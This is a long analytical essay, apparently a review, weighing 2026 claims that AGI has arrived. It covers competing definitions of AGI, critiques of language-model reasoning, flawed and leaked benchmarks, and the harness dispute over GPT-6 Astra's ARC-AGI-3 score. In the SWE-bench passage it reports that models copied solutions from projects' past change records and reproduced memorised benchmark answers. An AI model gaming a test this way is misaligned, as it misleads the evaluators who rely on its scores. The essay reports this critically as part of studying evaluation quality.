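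They defend the fifth premise by considering, one at a time, the abilities that models lack. Models invent facts, but people have false memories. Models have no body, but Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Models do not set their own goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one year.

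In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI has always meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They accuse Chen and colleagues of replacing this standard with good scores on well-known tests, which developers can train for. They also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons in a 1964 experiment learned to pick out photographs containing people, even ones they had never seen, but this did not show that pigeons could reason abstractly. More recently, a comparison found that language models and people often gave news sources the same ratings, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

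Holding back is a behaviour, so the news-rating result counts against the models even if only behaviour matters. The reply's economic evidence is weaker. The reply cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is a projection of economic gains, and a system could be very capable long before firms had reorganised to use it.

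Commenting on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued against inferring intelligence from behaviour. He wrote that a large enough look-up table could answer anything a judge typed, yet nobody would call it intelligent. No one could build such a table, because messages of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 allow $10^{300}$ possibilities and the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. A real machine that answers well must therefore use a more compact method than storing every reply. Maudlin accepts this and says his point was conceptual. His better argument is that what we know about a machine's origins affects what we can infer from its answers. A person who solves a problem unaided has probably never read the solution, but a model's training data, drawn from much of the internet, may include it.

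Some of this dispute concerns facts. Experimenters can measure whether models stay accurate on unfamiliar problems and whether their confidence falls when the evidence is poor. The rest concerns what "general intelligence" means. Chen and colleagues agree that present models do not form independent goals, but deny that general intelligence requires it, and no experiment will settle that. Their definition doesn't settle it either. They start from a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", but when critics mention tasks that need a body, Chen and colleagues call the human standard a bias. Daniel Story pointed out this shift on Daily Nous. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the essay also switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A reader could easily accept the modest claim about "general intelligence" and come away believing that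 a machine can now do a scientist's job.

### Three definitions applied

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, for the original standard. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. One of their example environments is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. With fair coins it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. The agent's overall score is

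$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, $E$ is a very broad set of environments that a computer could simulate, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program describing $\mu$, so that simpler environments count for more. No general method can compute $K$, so nobody can calculate the score exactly, and the formula has no mark for human level. It supports the reply's demand for breadth. It does not support the objection about processes, because Legg and Hutter deliberately left out how the agent works.

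"Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, compares AI systems with percentiles of skilled adults. As Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel summarise it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. AlphaGo is a Virtuoso system but a narrow one, and the language models of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI". On this scale, an enthusiast who says that a form of AGI has arrived and a critic who says that it falls short of an ordinary skilled adult can both be right. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels,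 finds that existing tests lack the robust comparisons with people that any such scale needs.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a usable test. It defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of test results, gives each 10 points, and adapts tests designed for people.

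| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

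Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the totals depend on the equal weights, and therefore recommend reporting the whole profile. GPT-5 would score 97% if only knowledge, language and mathematics counted, and zero if its weakest ability set the total. Its 57% doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work.

The score of zero for storing memories is open to dispute. A model's weights do not change while people use it, but a product can save notes and read them back later. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds for missing memory "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disagreed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, calling it a detail whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad and saying scratchpads had gone "unreasonably far". An evaluator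 could test whether a system with notes still knows next month what it learned today. Whether the notes count as the AI's own memory depends on whether one defines the AI as the model alone or the whole product.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a prompt or has to act on its own. The *Nature* authors disagree on this point.

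### Two announcements in September 2026

Brockman told reporters at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, "Welcome to the AGI era." He left users to decide whether the model qualified as AGI, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was vaguer in the Stratechery interview, calling AGI "almost this blurry thing" and saying that either the previous model, Astra itself or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

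Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." Nvidia had made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman had proposed testing whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it could, with the qualification, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever" (Fortune, 2026). The test was specific, but few researchers would accept it.

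*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, found that neither man's September statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web reports instead that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. But the charter refers to "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as the Australian magazine Information Age notes. Brockman used neither phrase in the remarks these outlets quote, so the AGI Society's finding seems right.

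Without a criterion, Astra's high test scores cannot confirm or refute either announcement. They also cannot settle the computer scientist Toby Walsh's reply in Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but he gave no example.

### Who moves the goalposts

Enthusiasts complain that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes this charge against Gary Marcus, a co-author of both *A Definition of AGI* and the *Nature* reply. It says he helped write a definition, then answered Huang with ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

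Marcus agreed the bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, months before the definition appeared, so he did not invent harder tests in response to Astra. The complaint that the tests are too hard is fairer. Some of the ten tasks are ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film, but three are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Marcus and Brundage set the pass mark at eight, so a system that did the other seven would still fail unless it also did something almost no person can do.

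Sceptics complain in turn that companies weaken the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining it as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting it is "sort of" here.

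But the original meaning was never as settled as the *Nature* reply suggests. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI, one of the earliest, included usefulness in industrial and military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* argued in 2023 that the models of the time had achieved generality. On that view, Brockman's new era began three years earlier than he says.

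Revising a test can be reasonable. Chess seemed to require general intelligence until a program won by brute search, and Legg and Hutter expected in 2007 that "our concept of intelligence will continue to evolve" with technology. Revising a test becomes suspicious when people do it only after seeing the result, or won't say what result would satisfy them.

### Errors that multiply

The best-known argument that language models can never reason reliably comes from Yann LeCun, who presented it in talks in 2023. Suppose each token that a model writes has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, independently of the others, and that the answer can never get back. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

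$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, 100 steps succeed about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time.

The arithmetic is right, but the premise that an answer can never recover is often false. A programmer who makes a mistake on one line can run the program, see it fail and fix the line, and a model with the right tools can do the same. Suppose a checker catches a share $d$ of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and makes the model retry until a step passes. The chance that a wrong step gets through falls from $e$ to

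$$e' = \frac{e(1-d)}{1-ed}$$

If the checker catches 99% of errors, $e'$ is about 0.01%, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 90% of the time. A chain of 10,000 steps would still succeed only about 36% of the time. The success rate stops falling toward zero if the model can also correct earlier mistakes. If a correct answer goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, and a wrong answer is corrected with probability 20%, the chance that the answer is right levels off at about 95%.

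LeCun's formula also predicts nothing until someone measures $e$. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens and gets the right answer half the time, its rate of fatal errors is at most about 7 per 100,000 tokens. As with Dreyfus's argument about chess, the exponential is real but doesn't show that engineers cannot work around it.

The argument still has some force where errors are hard to detect. Software tests catch many mistakes in code, but nothing comparable exists for a business strategy or a historical interpretation. A model that checks its own work may also repeat its mistakes. LeCun conceded that a major redesign might fix the problem. His defenders could say that a model with a checker is such a redesign, in which case the dispute is about what counts as a language model.

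### Meaning from text alone

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language (the marks on the page) has no way to learn meaning, which they defined as the link between expressions and what speakers intend by them. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and begins to impersonate one of the people. It manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words to sticks or bears.

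Bender and Koller also gave an example that others could check. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", and when it failed, they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. OpenAI reported the same year that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in one of its tests after seeing some worked examples.

GPT-3 may have produced the right sums without understanding them, but if so, the argument sets no limit on what models can do. Its premise has also become less relevant, because developers now train models on images and on the results of running code. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn some meaning from training data that connects words to the world.

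### Proofs that some outputs must be false

Ziwei Xu and colleagues published a proof in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. They call an output a hallucination if it differs from the correct answer, which they represent as a function $f$ from questions to answers. List all the models as $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and all the questions as $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ Then choose $f$ so that

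$$f(s_i) \notin \{h_1(s_i), \ldots, h_i(s_i)\}$$

The first model is wrong about every question, the second is wrong from the second question onwards, and so on. Every model on the list is wrong infinitely often.

The proof is valid, but it defines the "correct" answers as whatever the models did not output. It doesn't show that any model must fail at medicine or geometry. It applies equally to a pocket calculator, and to people if a computer could in principle simulate how they answer. It also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever an answer exists.

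In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proved a result closer to practice about base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Facts such as strangers' birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess those that aren't in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a well-calibrated base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appears once matters because it can be used to estimate how many other birthdays are missing from the data.

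This limits what a model can recall, but not what it can deduce from facts it has. A person asked for strangers' birthdays could do better only by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a program can avoid hallucination entirely by using a fixed database and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

They blame the persistence of hallucination partly on scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing always pays. They suggest choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

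$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. With $t$ at 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure does better to say that it doesn't know.

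## Benchmark scores as evidence

Besides deciding how to score guesses, the people who produce a benchmark result have to pick the questions, write the answer key, keep the answers out of the models' training data and build the harness that connects a model to the test. A mistake in any of these steps can give a model credit for an ability it lacks. It can also hide an ability the model has, which matters just as much when judging a sceptical claim.

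### What a "reasoning" test measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how much attention benchmark designers pay to construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and filtered them by keyword, then with a language model, then by hand, leaving 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A group of 29 specialists then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper.

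About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but researchers dispute nearly half of those definitions. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 32% included a comparison with people, which any claim of human-level performance needs.

The choice of questions can also mislead. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

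The review is limited because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), and because its sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A benchmark can still be useful when its paper has weaknesses. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid test of that subject. They are less comfortable with treating GSM8K scores as a measure of logical reasoning. They also think leaked questions have probably raised scores over time, because models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind.

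Comparing scores can show whether tests with different names measure different things, which reading papers cannot. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks with saturated or unreliable results, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities and the tests capture them, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. But the rankings agreed about as closely across the two labels as within them.

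Test format also mattered. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. One widely used test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

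These results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing, because models that do better on one kind of task tend to do better on most others. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for any such general advantage. Until someone does, first place on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate abilities from one general advantage, the sheer size of the model. The data were the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, from following logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. Factor analysis, a standard method in psychology, explains many scores by a few hidden abilities:

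$$B = LF + E$$

Here $B$ is the table of scores, $F$ holds each model's hidden abilities, $L$ gives the degree to which each task draws on each ability, and $E$ is error. Applied to the raw scores, this method produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. It also rose with the number of weights in the model, so Kearns suspected that it was largely a stand-in for size. The alternative that Kearns proposed makes size an explicit cause of each ability:

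$$F_{kj} = w_k \log n_j + \varepsilon_{kj}$$

where $F_{kj}$ is ability $k$ of model $j$, $n_j$ is the model's number of weights, $w_k$ is the effect of size on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{kj}$ is whatever size does not explain. It also lets scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows, since no score can exceed 100%. This version found three main factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as short reasoning and common sense, and the third as keeping track of a situation over many steps.

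This is a sensible way to study what a test measures, but the results are tentative. The new method predicted scores on left-out tasks with a smaller average error than an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.64$). Kearns says the size term showed that the dominant factor was an illusion, yet a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term found almost the same three factors. All three factors also still correlate with size.

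### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of programming ability. It has 500 tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. The model receives a description of a fault and the surrounding code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 tasks for unfair ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair tasks remained in the benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name. A programmer who fixed the fault correctly but chose another name would fail.

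The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that OpenAI reviewed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task correctly might have scored only around 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, it could not find many that were too easy to pass.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the model's chain of thought included a detail that the hidden tests required and that came from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini reproduced the description and the fix for one task when given little more than the task's ID number. This is good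 evidence that the models had seen some of the answers in training, though it does not measure how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

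If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that they accept an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

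Errors in FrontierMath, the set of unpublished problems whose difficulty Terence Tao overestimated, seem mostly to have made models look worse. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June and described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and kept 338. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to a repost of Epoch's announcement in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Anyone who had cited the earlier scores as proof of how badly AI does research-level mathematics was relying partly on the problem setters' mistakes.

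### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests come from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small, handmade two-dimensional games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what each action does and what the goal is, then use what they have learned on later levels.

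ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline, so a model that finishes a level by long trial and error loses credit.

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's own records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The human baseline also leaves out people who gave up on a level, so matching it means doing as well as a typical successful player.

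ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished games, using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features keep the private reasoning from earlier moves and summarise the conversation when it grows too long.

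| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Better memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. The model scored 34 points higher on the second harness with reasoning switched off than on the first at maximum effort.

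OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness settings, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web repeated the comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

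Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8%, because both models played under the same conditions. Of the 92 points between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9%, 55 remain when the harness is the same, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness. Sol would have gained from that change too, as OpenAI had shown five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. OpenAI gave no such figure for the unpublished games, so these results don't show how far Sol would have trailed Astra there if both had used the changed harness.

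OpenAI's complaint about the Standard harness was reasonable, though the company had an interest in making it. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve that reasoning, but the harness discarded it after every action. Sol still had its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Changing the two settings tripled the score and cut the model's output to a sixth. Firestone's examples from psychology support this kind of check.

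ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to work with the Standard harness, and that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. Both harnesses seem worth using. The result with the developer's own memory features is more useful for choosing a product, but finding out which model improved requires holding the harness fixed.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the second harness as inaccessible to rival developers. But TNW points out that it uses documented features available to any developer, and that rivals can build their own harnesses. Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. This makes Astra's 99.9% weaker evidence that Astra can do something other models can't.

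The dispute also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records. The foundation concluded that the models identified what an action did but failed to work out how the whole game worked. Some of these failures may have occurred because the harness made the models forget, but others look more like misunderstanding. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. It carried a version of this theory into the second level and never recovered. Completing a level efficiently can therefore be poor evidence that a model has understood the game.

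With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI, and now accepts that, by its own measure, they no longer are. It calls the result a major milestone but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the world is messier. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Brockman's announcement of an AGI era on the same day went well beyond what the test can support.

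Another reason to be cautious about the comparison with people is that counting actions measures how much experience of a new game a player needs, but not what the player learned beforehand. Astra had already trained on far more text and practice problems than a person could get through in a lifetime.

The gain also didn't extend evenly to other tests. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the Standard harness, but the two models tied at 61 on Artificial Analysis' broad index of model performance. Epoch AI's index put Astra ahead, 166 to 162. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

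### Why the tests keep falling

François Chollet published the first ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 76% at the end of that year. A harder second version appeared in March 2025, when the best models scored in single digits. OpenAI now reports 98.5% for Astra on the first test and 95.0% on the second. No leading model reached 1% on the third test when it was released in March 2026. Models took about five years to score well on the first test, less than a year and a half on the second, and about six months on the third, given a suitable harness.

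Benchmarks keep becoming saturated partly because designers choose tasks that current models fail. The 19 tasks that Kearns analysed, for example, come from a collection limited to tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. A low opening score results from this selection, so it is weak evidence of how far AI is from human level. Once a test becomes popular, developers also concentrate on methods that do well on it. Bean and colleagues warn that this can inflate scores even if no question leaks.

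But weak tests can't account for everything. OpenAI's launch results include two computer security tests. The first, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. Because the models might have been trained on material about those vulnerabilities, OpenAI built another version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%.

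The drop from 100% to 39% suggests that familiarity helped a great deal with the older set, although the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder. Leaked answers do not easily explain Astra's lead over Sol on the newer set. These are OpenAI's own figures, and TNW reports that the company changed Sol's score to 11.5% after publication and then considered changing it back. Astra is well ahead with either number. In this case, the perfect score overstated the model's ability, but the improvement was real.

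ARC Prize's failed prediction about efficiency is also evidence that ability is rising, because the foundation had designed the test around a weakness it expected to last. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% on unpublished games, with the same harness, is even better evidence.

If a benchmark's questions are unpublished, a high score is unlikely to come from memorised answers. But developers can still train a model on similar tasks, and outsiders have a harder time spotting mistakes in the questions. Epoch took about a year and a half to correct errors in FrontierMath's unpublished problems.

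In September 2026 Epoch AI announced a different kind of test, FrontierMath Erdős, made up of 68 significant mathematical problems that were still open in August. No solutions could have leaked, because none were known. The test can reveal exceptional ability, since a model that solves a problem has done something no mathematician had managed. But a model that solves none may still be as good as an ordinary mathematician, who couldn't solve them either.

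A more useful test of human-level performance would give people and models the same new tasks, with the same time, notes and tools. A good result would justify saying that a particular system, with its harness, does about as well as those people on tasks of that kind. It wouldn't show how the model found its answers, or whether its method would still work if the questions changed slightly.

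## Experiments on how models reach their answers

Researchers have two main ways to find out how a model reaches its answers. They can change a problem in a way that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands it, or they can study the model's reasoning, in the text it writes or in the computation behind that text.

### New names, new numbers and an irrelevant clause

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates. A program filled in different names and numbers to produce 50 new versions of each question that needed the same steps as the original. The researchers gave these 5,000 questions to 25 language models, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

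Changing only the names in the questions had a small effect on scores, and changing the numbers lowered them more. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, perhaps because the originals were in their training data. GPT-4o's score dropped very little.

Accuracy fell most when researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this cut accuracy by more than 65% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and by 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models tested. Several models still did poorly when the prompt included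 eight solved versions of the same question without the distracting clause, though some weaker models improved a good deal. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data.

"GSM-Symbolic" also treats the variation in a model's scores across sets of new questions as a sign of fragility. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. But luck alone could produce a gap of that size. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores over 50 sets of 100 will typically differ by about 18 points.

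Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main comparison on 20 of the original models, all of them open models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They estimated the effect of a new version with

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bV + u_i$$

where $p$ is the chance of a right answer, $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the data, and $u_i$ allows template $i$ to be easier or harder than average. The last term matters because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Eight models showed a statistically significant drop, meaning one that chance would rarely produce. After a correction for having tested 20 models, only Microsoft's phi-2 did.

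The other drops may still have been real. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, by an average of about five points across all 20, and a test with only 100 original questions can easily miss a difference that small. But the scores may have fallen together simply because the new versions contained larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the numbers were not significantly larger, but Długosz and colleagues found that they were. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

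Długosz and colleagues also had the models write short Python programs, so that a computer did the arithmetic. In the original format, phi-2's score had fallen from 60% on the original questions to 40% on the new ones. With programs, it scored 63% and 67%, so it had probably been setting the problems up correctly and getting the sums wrong. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a mathematical model, handled larger numbers without difficulty in the original format, but their scores still dropped on the new questions. Those drops were no longer statistically significant when the researchers changed the format of the worked examples. The researchers think these two models were relying on patterns from their training data.

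The finding that new versions of the problems lower scores therefore holds in a weaker form, but it cannot support a conclusion about language models in general. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of irrelevant clauses, so that result still stands for 2024 models. The systems that have since saturated FrontierMath probably no longer make errors such as subtracting kiwis from a total because they are small, but success on hard problems is only indirect evidence that a model ignores irrelevant clauses in easy ones.

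### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 several of the same researchers at Apple made a stronger claim. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the other $n-1$ on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

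$$T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the work, but the method stays the same.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle with five disks almost every time, but its accuracy was close to zero from eight disks on. The other reasoning models' accuracy also collapsed, though at different sizes. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write shorter chains of thought, even though it was well below its length limit. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles and did worse on those of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed on the hardest. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

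In a comment titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment mistook a limit on output length for a limit on reasoning. The models had to list every move, at about 10 tokens each, and could write at most 64,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the comment.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list |
|---|---|---|
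| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

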